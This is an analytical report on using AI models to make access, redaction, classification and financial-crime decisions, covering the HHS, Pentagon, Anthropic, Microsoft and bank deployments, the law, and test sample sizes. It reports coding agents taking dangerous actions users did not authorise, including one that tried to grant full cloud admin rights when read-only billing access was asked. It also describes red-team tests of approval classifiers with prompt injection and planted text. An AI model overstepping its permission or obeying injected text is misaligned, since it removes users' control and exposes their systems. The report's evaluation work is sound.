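HHS presented results in November 2026, and Robles (2026) covered them on November 30 in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and doesn't name the supplier, but the technology is probably the Anata system. In the main example, the software processed 13,089 pages from 1,102 documents in 8 hours and 4 minutes and made 148,813 redactions, about 11 a page. HHS puts the error rate at under 5% and says the software missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages people checked by hand.

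The error rate is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures. If it is the share of redactions that were wrong, a rate just under 5% would allow more than 7,000 mistakes in this batch. If it is the share of pages or documents with a mistake, the limit is about 650 pages or about 55 documents. It could also combine missed secrets and needless redactions.

The claim that the software missed nothing depends on how many pages people checked, which the overview leaves out. If a random sample of *n* pages contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 100 clean pages, up to 3% of the batch, or about 390 pages, might contain a missed identifier. After 1,000 clean pages, the limit would be about 39 pages. These limits don't hold if staff picked the pages for convenience rather than at random.

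The tool also proposes redactions for trade secrets and commercial information. These are harder to identify than names, addresses and identifying numbers, because a reviewer has to judge what a competitor could learn from a passage. The overview gives no separate accuracy figure for these harder redactions.

The most serious omission is the rate of needless redaction. Counting missed names isn't enough to judge the software, because software that blacked out every word would miss none. Eleven redactions a page might be right for medical complaints or staff lists but far too many for policy memos, so the total doesn't show whether the software redacted too much. The health department could measure the rate by having staff count the wrongly redacted passages in a few hundred random pages.

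HHS says that human analysts review and approve every suggestion. At five seconds per redaction, one person would need more than 200 hours, or over five weeks of full-time work, to review all 148,813. The eight hours therefore cover only the machine's processing, and the overview doesn't include the time people spend on review. It compares the result with "voluminous reviewer-days" of manual work but gives no measured human baseline for speed or accuracy.

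Approving suggested redactions is also a poor way to find what the software missed. An analyst who checks each suggestion can reject the unnecessary ones, but she will find a name the model overlooked only if she reads the rest of the page, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

### The Pentagon's classification pilot

The State Department and HHS use software to decide what they can release, while the Pentagon plans to use it earlier, when officials first decide what is secret. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave the department six months, until early April 2027, to start its small trial. Lawrence reports that the Air Force's top civilian official will be in charge and that the trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools that the Air Force developed.

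If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. That could mean a master record of officials' decisions, which staff and software could search when they mark new documents, or a system that proposes or makes the decisions itself. Whether the law allows a machine to do that is a separate question.

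A master record would address several faults that auditors have found, such as classification guides that omit a level and programmes that classify the same information differently. It would also be fairly safe to introduce, because a named official would still be responsible for each entry. A system that made original classification decisions would have to predict the damage from a leak, and none of the experiments described so far tested whether a model can do this.

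In his memo, Feinberg blames "dysfunction" in current procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data in separate systems and slow innovation. He also argues that releasing information late erodes public trust. In an August notice, the Air Force had asked companies for ideas to replace a "manual, human-intensive" process. According to the notice, hundreds of officials make original decisions, and the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

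The backlog is enough to explain why officials find automation attractive. The State Department's reviewers can handle at most eight million pages a year, so 140 million pages would take them more than 17 years. But the department chose cables partly because they needed no scanning, which Charlston calls expensive and problematic. Small error rates also matter at this scale, since one mistake per 1,000 pages would mean 140,000 mistakes.

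The State Department's results are weak support for ACME for other reasons too. Its reviewers had already made decisions on hundreds of thousands of similar cables, and they only had to choose between two answers about secrets that had mostly expired. Someone marking a new weapons report has to choose the right classification level while the secret is still current.

Josh Wallin, the think-tank fellow, sees some promise in the plan. He told Lawrence that automation could help where people over-protect, under-protect or mislabel information, and that most of this information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to be worrying. He worries that a faster system could accidentally share the rest before anyone noticed. He also pointed out that allies would receive information sooner, and some may have poor cybersecurity. An adversary could then steal information from an ally that it couldn't steal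 from the United States. Even a perfectly accurate classifier wouldn't remove that risk, because the stolen document might have been correctly marked for sharing.

Wallin also questioned how short the pilot seemed. Classification errors can take a long time to surface, so a short trial could measure speed and agreement with officials quite well but miss most of the harm they cause.

The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use. The choice matters a lot because models have performed so differently in tests of labelling and access. On 24 November, Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) returned to the Air Force system and said it was meant to make a growing volume of classified material easier to manage. That was only seven weeks after the memo, so the rollout is evidence of the department's commitment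 to the plan, but not yet of the system's accuracy.

### Background checks for security clearances

The government also uses AI in background investigations for security clearances, which come before any decision about access. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an official of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency says the aim is to use AI "to make these little tiny decisions, and then bring that up to ...". By this description, people still make the final judgment about the applicant, using what the software has prepared.

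A small step performed by the software can still determine the outcome. Suppose it finds a fraud conviction under the applicant's name that could belong to her or to a namesake. If the software wrongly discards the record, the official receives a clean file and has no reason to refuse her. If it wrongly keeps the record, she may lose a job over someone else's crime, although she can at least object. The largest losses in Huyut's sanctions test came from a similar early step.

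The agency says checks are going from months to hours, but that doesn't show they are accurate, since a check that missed the conviction would have been just as quick.

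## Company deployments in access approval and compliance

Some companies already let a language model make access decisions alone, mostly about what other software may do. Anthropic has published the most detailed results, for a system that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent. Microsoft's agents mainly advise administrators, and banks mainly use AI to sort alerts for human investigators. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell these systems or services.

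### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software for a user. It can delete files, change shared systems and send data elsewhere, so it originally asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Each prompt required the user to make a small decision about a program's access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic worried that users had stopped reading them, so it introduced auto mode, in which a model decides instead.

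Ordinary software first lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. A classifier, which at launch ran on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, judges the riskier ones in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action with written-out reasoning, and the second answer is final. It works from a list of more than twenty kinds of forbidden action, which customers can edit, and must also judge whether the user authorised the action. If it keeps blocking actions in the same session, the decisions go back to the user.

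| Test cases | Error measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' normal work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the tool block far fewer harmless actions but more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would prevent about 800 needless blocks for each extra dangerous action it allowed. That trade-off may be good for a personal project but terrible for a hospital's database.

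The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it. The test therefore omits dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to recognise.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The models in the clinic experiment also did worse at judging permission than content. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and says it should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

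Miss rates also depend heavily on the test cases. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an outside stress test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

### Auto mode against human approval

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers but left it optional for large organisations. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were by then approving 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment to see how people respond to a request they should refuse.

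A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

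A second check by a human would have added little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. Requiring approval from both auto mode and the testers would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

This is strong evidence against relying on people who approve dozens of prompts while trying to do something else, but weaker evidence about security staff. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, had no project of their own at risk, and did not have approving access as their main task. Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands they refused. A bank's access manager who handles ten requests a day might do much better than 13.6%, though nobody tested this.

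In Anthropic's other comparison, a model graded the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the software flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, such harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall.

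Anthropic also commissioned the safety company Apollo Research to test the classifier under attack. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. An update that corrects every copy of a model at once can therefore also introduce new errors in every copy.

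In a separate evaluation, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approval check, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds. The results for OpenAI's coding agent are better evidence that an automatic reviewer can help. Attacks on it succeeded 19.0% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's reviewer switched on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

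In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and auto mode stopped Claude when it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. A tired administrator could easily approve that role, since the request was legitimate and the role would have provided the billing access.

Counting blocked actions is a poor way to judge a classifier that approves or blocks them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would produce the same figure in sessions averaging about 26 checked actions, even if every action were harmless. Gusto would have to examine the denials to know how many were correct.

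### Microsoft's agents

Microsoft has built agents for three jobs that security staff do, and in each case the agent mostly makes recommendations. The first, the Access Review Agent, helped managers with periodic access reviews. According to Microsoft, a fixed scoring formula, not a language model, produced the agent's "approve" or "deny" recommendation. The formula used factors such as whether the employee had signed in, had recently changed jobs or had left the company. A language model then summarized the reasons and discussed them with the manager, who made the final decision.

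This design keeps the recommendation consistent and easy to audit. But a well-written explanation may make a manager more likely to accept the score, whether or not the score is right. Microsoft cancelled the agent's general release because of customer feedback and scheduled the trial version to end on 27 March 2026. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a log of edits to the company's manuals, records the removal of the agent's section a few days later. Customers may have disliked the agent's accuracy, its price or its limit of 35 decisions per review, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the recommendations were bad.

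The second agent looks for gaps in sign-in policies, such as rules requiring a second proof of identity. It can create a new policy by itself, but only in "report-only" mode, which records what the policy would have done without enforcing it. According to Microsoft, the agent changes an existing policy only after an administrator approves. An administrator must also review and accept the agent's plan for rolling out a new policy, which starts with small, low-risk groups.

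Microsoft tested this agent in a randomised trial, which is rare in this field. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Microsoft researchers Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) recruited 162 freelance administrators, most with more than three years' experience in identity management. They assigned 79 to work with the agent's suggestions and 83 to work without them, all in a simulated small organisation. Both groups could use web searches and other AI tools.

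| Task | Average score without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find two similar policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find which standard policies are missing | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a gradual rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Bring new users under existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |

The highest possible score on each task was 1. The total score rose by 48%, and average time fell from 62 minutes to 40, or by 43% after adjusting for the difference in accuracy. Because assignment was random, the agent probably caused the improvement, at least among freelancers in a simulation.

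Even with the agent's help, the administrators did badly at finding missing policies, which is probably the most important of the four tasks for security. Bono and colleagues did not score the agent's suggestions separately, so the low score could mean that the suggestions were incomplete or that administrators ignored good ones. These problems need different remedies. On the last task, administrators got full marks for choosing the right policy and at least half of the right users, so they could leave nearly half of the unprotected accounts unprotected and still count as correct. The trial also did not measure over-reliance, for example by including bad suggestions to see who accepted them.

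Microsoft's third agent sorts data-loss alerts, which ordinary software raises when someone may have shared sensitive information improperly. It marks each alert as "needs attention" or "less urgent", or leaves it uncategorised. Customers can tell it in plain language what to prioritise. If a customer turns the option on, it can also send daily reminders to the last person who edited a file, asking them to remove the sensitive information. The agent does not change existing policies or their enforcement, according to a Microsoft notice.

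Although this agent officially only sets priorities, a low ranking can in effect dismiss an alert. Microsoft says that of every 66 new alerts a day, companies fail to investigate nearly a third because of the time it takes, and analysts at such a company will probably never open an alert marked "less urgent". Microsoft uses the figure to sell the agent, which is a fair argument, since analysts who can't read everything already neglect some alerts without any ranking. To find out whether the agent's ranking is an improvement, a company would have to investigate a random sample of the alerts the agent ranked low.

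### Banks and money-laundering alerts

Banks have the same problem on a larger scale when they review alerts about suspicious payments. Dismissing an alert about a money launderer is like wrongly disclosing data, because the bank allows a payment that its rules prohibit.

In June 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, published four case studies in *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). *4 Ways Hong Kong Banks Fight Financial Crime Using AI* (Rowena, 2026) summarises the results. At one global bank, which monitors more than a billion transactions a month, false alarms fell by 60%, detection of suspicious activity rose two- to fourfold, and investigations took about half as long. The bank's system scores the risk of customers and payments using models trained on its own crime data, rather than having a chatbot read alerts, so the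 results are only indirect evidence about language models.

Few banks report both better detection and a lighter workload. But the bank's fourfold rise in detection doesn't measure how much money laundering it misses, because nobody knows how much there is. If it used to catch 2% of launderers, for example, it would now catch 8% and still miss most of them.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move stolen funds. In its first month of real use, with three full-time analysts, over 89% of its alerts proved right, compared with 61% under the old rules. The system also found mules that the rules had missed. However, a system can reach such high precision by raising alerts only about obvious cases. A month is also a short test, because some accounts that look innocent at first later turn out to belong to mules.

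Banks are now trying language models on money-laundering investigations. FIS, which supplies software to banks, is working with Anthropic on an agent that gathers evidence from a bank's systems and picks out the riskier cases. According to A-Team Insight's *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI*, BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the agent's first users, and investigators still review the cases.

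*Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports on a December test by Bretton AI, which sells AI services to banks. Bretton gave 14 recent models 79 money-laundering alerts to investigate. To pass a case, a model had to make the right decision about escalation and write an accurate record that the bank could defend. Gemini 4 Argon passed most often, at 43%, and every model failed the same 24 cases. In cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%.

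A model could reach the right decision and still fail because of its paperwork, so Randall misreads the pass rate in concluding that AI catches less than half at best. On the decision alone, the models agreed with human analysts 65% of the time. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how often two analysts would agree with each other. More worryingly, eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent activity, although refusing when in doubt would be safer for a bank.

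An earlier test had a similar result. Cove Labs, which evaluates AI models, tried leading models on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts, and the best ones got a third of the risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, 2026, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*).

### What companies measure

Time saved is the easiest result to measure and publish. In the HKMA's trials of generative AI, banks prepared reports on suspicious transactions 30% to 80% faster, and the time to process some documents fell from a day to about five minutes, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. Faster reports are a benefit if they are as good as before, but the time saved doesn't measure their quality, since leaving out a suspicious payment would probably also make a report quicker to write.

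Anthropic says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Auto mode may not explain the difference, since teams that adopt new tools early may already have been more productive. The count also excludes any damage that a wrongly approved command might do.

Agreement with staff is a better measure, but it counts the staff's mistakes as correct and doesn't separate missed launderers from needless escalations. To compare a model with the people it would replace, a bank would have to give both the same alerts, including some it had already investigated to find the true answer. In the sanctions experiment, for example, the workload figures alone would not have shown a manager that the models Huyut tested cleared about 2% of the listed people.

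Companies understandably publish time savings first, because they can measure them in the first week, long before most wrongful disclosures come to light. Auto mode is unusual because Anthropic published miss rates, results under attack and a human baseline, though all came from tests it ran or paid for. The tests cover commands issued by a coding agent, so the figures don't measure how well auto mode would handle an employee's request for a payroll file.

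Spending more on AI surveillance does not guarantee savings. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey commissioned by Shield, which sells such systems. The survey found that banks had increased their spending on AI surveillance, but more than 90% still worked in "alert-heavy environments", and false alarms had not fallen meaningfully since 2024.

### How many let a model decide alone

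Surveys usually count how many organisations use AI, not how many let it make final decisions. Chartis Research found that nearly all banks use some form of AI against financial crime. One in three has it fully operational in fraud prevention, and over 20% have it fully operational in monitoring for money laundering. "Fully operational" covers both models that block payments by themselves and models that only rank alerts. Most of these systems use older kinds of machine learning.

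In the HKMA's report, Rowena writes that most Hong Kong banks use AI somewhere in risk or compliance, but only some use it to support decisions beyond streamlining work, and fewer still use autonomous agents in their core detection systems. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, who heads the regulator's anti-money-laundering work, said AI applications now sometimes make decisions rather than only assisting.

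Software developers have gone much further. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 began with all permission prompts switched off. Auto mode would give those users a check they didn't have. Convenience is a large part of its appeal. Sid Chaudhary, head of product at the software company Intempt, told InfoQ (2026) that a user can now start Claude and "actually walk away".

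Open Identity Platform's *Using Large Language Models (LLMs) in Access Management*, from June 2025, found no well-known company using a language model to manage access. It argues against using one for individual access decisions. These decisions typically depend on at most about a hundred facts about the user and the session, so simpler software can handle them. A large organisation makes thousands of them an hour, so using a language model would be slow and expensive, and a wrong answer could let an attacker in. It recommends using language models for periodic audits instead, where they can search for unused or excessive permissions and a specialist can check the results.

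Aadithya Francis, who has worked on access management for 20 years, reached a similar conclusion in a May 2026 article for ISC2, a professional association for security staff. Francis accepts the main argument for automation, that approvers have too many requests and approve them without thinking. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders have begun to worry that reviewing AI has the same effect.

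Francis still opposes letting AI grant access to sensitive systems. An auditor may ask why someone kept a privileged permission, and a model's explanation, written after the fact, may not give the real reason. Models trained on past approvals also repeat the bad ones, which Francis has seen happen. A model that can see everyone's permissions might reveal things that most human reviewers aren't allowed to know.

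Francis has deployed AI to flag risky or unusual access, suggest roles and summarise requests for the person who decides. Francis would eventually let it decide alone in narrow, low-risk areas and keep people in charge of valuable systems. In Auto mode, by contrast, fixed rules approve harmless actions and the model judges riskier ones. Francis's arrangement limits the damage from a mistake, but it may leave the model with cases that a policy gate could have handled with fewer resources.

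## What trust would require: rules, measurement and accountability

An organisation can assess whether to trust a model only indirectly, by checking whether the law allows the model to decide, how often it errs, how far an error can spread and who is accountable for it. Each check takes money or time, and some rule out certain uses.

### Who may lawfully decide

A law can forbid automated decisions, or it can allow them and require someone to be accountable for the result. A ban applies however accurate the system is, but an organisation can usually meet an accountability requirement by naming a responsible official and giving that person real control.

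American law effectively bars language models from making original classification decisions. Executive Order 13526 defines an original classification authority as "an individual authorized in writing", and every delegation must identify the official by name or position. A model may draft a decision for such an official, but the official must still judge what damage a leak would do. An official who signed a batch of drafts unread would struggle to show that they had made that judgment.

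The order was still in force in August 2026, when the head of ISOO, the government's secrecy watchdog, said in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that it defines the classification rules. ISOO's list of notices to agencies runs to 4 November and announces no replacement. The Pentagon's new system may therefore record or propose original classification decisions, but it could not make them unless the president changed the order. Such a change is possible, since Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* reports that a presidential memorandum calls for an extensive rewrite of the Biden administration's limits on military AI.

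The rule for derivative classification is closer to a requirement that someone be accountable for each marking. Every marking must carry the name or personal identifier of the person who applied it, and that person loses the authority to mark documents if she goes two years without training. The order doesn't prohibit her from using software to draft the marking. But if she never reads the drafts, she is putting her name to decisions she didn't make and can face sanctions for negligence.

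The order is vaguer about access. An agency head or designee must find a person eligible, but the definition of need-to-know doesn't require an individual to decide whether that person needs the information. The directives and agency rules that fill in the details may be stricter.

Whether a person or the model makes the decision, the model must run on a system that the rules allow. ISOO (2026) told agencies in March that the existing rules on classified and controlled information apply in full to AI systems. Staff may not enter such information into a system connected to the internet or to other infrastructure that lacks the necessary approval. This rules out ordinary commercial chatbots, even for simple labelling of a controlled file.

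Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Labelling a memo or refusing an employee one spreadsheet will seldom have such effects, but locking a contractor out of every system she needs for her work might.

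An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a person who always agrees with the machine. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score was a decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a model's recommendation could count as the decision if managers nearly always follow it.

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires a hospital to identify which classes of staff need which categories of health information, and to make reasonable efforts to limit their access accordingly. The hospital may use standard procedures for routine disclosures, but for others it must develop criteria and review each request individually. The rule doesn't ban automation or specify that a human must do the reviewing, but the hospital is responsible for the outcome. The rule exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, so a model that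 applied it to every request would wrongly refuse some doctors.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include some used to monitor workers or make decisions about their employment. A program that only labels files would not normally count as high-risk, but one that scores employees by how suspicious their file access looks might. An employer using a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

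### How many documents a test needs

The executive order already requires agencies to review representative samples of their classification decisions. It doesn't specify how large the samples should be, and a small sample would give only a rough estimate of a model's error rate.

Suppose a model misses a share *m* of sensitive documents. If an agency tests it on *n* sensitive documents chosen at random, the chance that it catches them all is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Once that chance falls below 5%, a test with no misses rules out a miss rate as high as *m* at 95% confidence. The number of documents required is therefore

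*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *m*)

For a miss rate of 1% this gives 298.1, so the agency needs 299 sensitive documents. For 0.1% it needs 2,995.

Finding those documents takes the most work. If 2% of an archive is sensitive, the agency has to draw about 15,000 documents at random to get 299 sensitive ones, and about 16,400 to be 95% sure of getting that many. Somebody then has to read every document drawn to identify the sensitive ones. At 21.5 documents an hour, the pace of the legal assessors in the 2008 search trial, one person would need about 17 weeks to read 15,000 documents. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 150,000 documents and three and a half years of that person's time.

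An auditor saves almost no reading by checking only the documents that the model cleared. If the model missed 1% of the sensitive documents in this archive, about one in every 4,900 cleared documents would be sensitive, so the auditor would have to read nearly 15,000 of them without finding one to be confident that the miss rate was lower. Testing the model on 299 documents that staff have already marked sensitive takes far less reading. But that sample leaves out the sensitive documents that staff overlooked, and the model may overlook those too.

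A test that allows no misses also fails many good models. The agency can allow one or two misses if it enlarges the sample. In each row of this table, a model that misses 1% of sensitive documents has at most a 5% chance of passing.

| Sensitive documents tested | Misses allowed | Random documents needed at 2% prevalence | Chance of passing if the model misses 0.5% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.1% |
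|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 14,950 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 23,650 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 31,400 | 39% | 97% |

The agency must choose the row before it sees any results, and limit how many times it tries. If it tested 20 prompts, each with a true miss rate of 1% and each on a fresh set of 299 documents, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. The final test should use documents that were not used to choose the prompt.

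All these figures assume that the documents are independent. If the 299 documents are 30 memos in about ten near-identical copies each, the test effectively covers only 30 documents, and a clean result rules out only miss rates above about 9.5%.

They also depend on a correct answer key. If the staff who prepared it missed a tenth of the sensitive documents and the model misses exactly the same ones, the model will still get a perfect score. Having two people label the sample independently would catch some of these mistakes but would roughly double the reading.

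Testing a model on a sample of ordinary files doesn't measure how well it handles an attacker, who doesn't pick documents at random. The result also doesn't carry over to a new version of the model, rewritten instructions or a different kind of file.

A real office's access log may contain very few requests that should be refused, because most people ask only for what they expect to get. The invented clinic had plenty because every person asked for every document. Testers can add invented requests to a real log, but these only measure how well the model handles the abuses the testers thought of.

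### Whether models should face a stricter test than staff

The executive order requires security officers to attend training, but no one requires new officers to classify 299 secret documents without a miss. The audits suggest that many officers would fail such a test. An agency that requires only models to pass it may be protecting a human process that is worse.

This is roughly the Pentagon's case for moving quickly. According to Lawrence, defence officials also argue that AI is too powerful to ignore while adversaries use it.

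Delaying the adoption of a model can do measurable harm. Suppose an agency handles 10,000 documents a year, 200 of them sensitive, and its staff miss 10% of the sensitive ones. The staff would leak 20 documents a year, while a model that missed 3% would leak six. If the agency keeps relying on staff for a year while it tests whether the model can get below 1%, it leaks 14 more documents than it would have with the model. To show only that the model misses less than 10%, the agency would need to test it on 29 sensitive documents without a miss. A random sample of about 1,450 documents would contain about that many, and one person could read it in under two weeks.

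I find this persuasive for ordinary mistakes. The staff's miss rate is a sensible limit for the model's, and an agency that hasn't measured the staff's rate should do so on the same documents. But a model with the same miss rate can still pose more risk, because its mistakes can repeat across thousands of files, an outsider can practise attacks on a copy of it, and its supplier can change it overnight. Extra safeguards against those dangers aren't a double standard. Logs, random checks and working appeals should apply to staff as well as models.

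### Dividing the work between model, person and gate

An access system can use a model in two main ways. The model can approve or deny each request as it arrives, or it can draft labels for an accountable person to approve and a policy gate to enforce.

A model that decides access requests can handle ones nobody foresaw, and nobody has to label the files beforehand. But the requester writes part of what the model reads, and so can try to deceive it. Thornton and colleagues prevented this by keeping the wording of the request out of the gate's decision. Their assistant, the model that fetches documents for people, has no credentials of its own and can reach only what the requester may see. The gate also decides before the assistant receives any content, because otherwise even the order of the search results could reveal something about files the requester may not open.

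The hybrid design also gives people less to approve. In the clinic, somebody would have to check 105 labels instead of up to 2,520 separate rulings. There are even fewer real choices to make, because the handwritten labels used only nine different access-control lists. If the medical director wrote those nine lists and assigned one to each type of document, the model would only have to recognise the type. It would not have to write the lists, which was the task models did worst in the clinic experiment.

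The approver may accept drafts without reading them, as people often do when checking a machine's work. Thornton and colleagues' labels apply to whole documents, so billing staff can see either all or none of a visit note that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code. Someone could still mislead the model that labels a document by planting a sentence in it. Requests that require judgement, such as the one for the salary file, still have to go to a person.

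**Default denial** works only if people can override it quickly in an emergency. The executive order makes an exception for threats to life, but officials who use it must disclose as little information as possible, to as few people as possible, and promptly tell the office where the information originated. A hospital could likewise let a doctor override the gate and have someone review every override the next day. A dishonest doctor could still get one look at the data before the review.

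Rules for referring a classification decision need to specify who decides and by when. Under the order, an employee without classification authority who produces something that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to an agency with that authority, which has 30 days to decide. A model that found a possible new secret could follow the same procedure, which suits its abilities because it would only have to notice the problem.

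**Separation of duties** means that no one person or program controls every step. Whoever writes the access policy shouldn't also approve the labels, and the supplier of the model shouldn't prepare its test. The model shouldn't be able to edit its own logs. A ministry can arrange this easily enough, but a clinic with one office manager will probably have to pay an outsider for some of it.

A useful log records the document, the draft label, the approver, the final ruling and the versions of the policy, instructions and model used. American agencies already have to keep some of this. Will (2026), in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*, reports that the National Archives wants them to retain AI results they rely on in making decisions, along with prompts used for official purposes. They don't have to retain commercial software they haven't significantly modified,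 so an agency could have a complete record of a decision but be unable to repeat it because the supplier has retired the model. To prevent this, the agency's contract would have to guarantee access to old versions. The log will also attract spies if it quotes the passages that the agency withheld.

Appeals are a safeguard only if somebody decides them. According to ISOO, the panel that hears final appeals over American classification decisions has more than 1,200 cases waiting, over half of them because an agency missed its deadline. Under ISOO's new procedures, the panel will look for cases where a single ruling can resolve several appeals, and its staff will require agencies to confirm that they have added its rulings to their classification guides. Applying rulings more widely would work even better with a gate or a model, because an organisation can apply a successful appeal to every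 similar file the same day.

**Rollback** restores earlier labels or an earlier policy. It stops further leaks but can't undo earlier ones, so the organisation also needs the log to find out who opened the affected files. The law makes public releases even harder to reverse. Once an agency has properly declassified and released information, the head of the agency must personally approve its reclassification in writing, document by document, and the agency must be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it. That procedure would be close to useless if a model wrongly released 500 cables. A court might instead treat the release as unauthorised. The cables would then remain formally classified, even though anyone could read them online.

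An agency should suspend a model's permission to decide whenever the model is updated, much as the order suspends officials who miss their training. The agency can run the old and new versions on the same files and have people read only those on which they differ, which is far less work than reading another 15,000. This comparison will miss any mistake that both versions make. ISOO distinguishes "closed" systems, whose behaviour stays fixed until someone changes them, from "open" ones that adapt as they run, and a closed system is clearly easier to test. But ISOO describes closed systems as giving consistent output for identical input, and lists pre-trained models as an example. The language models in the clinic experiment did not give consistent output, so agencies should still test a frozen model with repeated runs.

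### Who answers for a wrongful disclosure

Francis, the access-management specialist, writes, "If an AI model grants inappropriate access, I am still accountable," and adds that the organisation is too. Francis also points out that there are no established standards for certifying or auditing machine learning in access control, so it is unclear how much testing is careful enough.

Organisations are unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares, and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Suing the supplier after a breach may help, but the two companies may disagree about what the supplier had agreed to protect, as Clorox and its help-desk contractor did. The contract needs to state who tests each update, who may see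 the logs and who pays for a breach.

Inside the organisation, blame tends to fall on the last person to handle the decision. Under the executive order, the sanctions for negligent disclosure range from a reprimand to dismissal. An approver who had ten seconds for each label could hardly be careful, and punishing her would not fix the cause. It would be fairer to hold her responsible only for mistakes she had the time and information to catch. The official who signed the policy should answer for a bad rule, and the manager who deployed the model should answer for its error rate and for any use beyond what the tests covered.

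The order also requires agencies to remove the classification authority of anyone who shows a pattern of error. The threat of punishment doesn't deter a model, but an agency can still apply this rule by switching the model off. To do that, the agency has to set an error limit in advance and give someone the power to enforce it over the objections of colleagues who have come to depend on the model.

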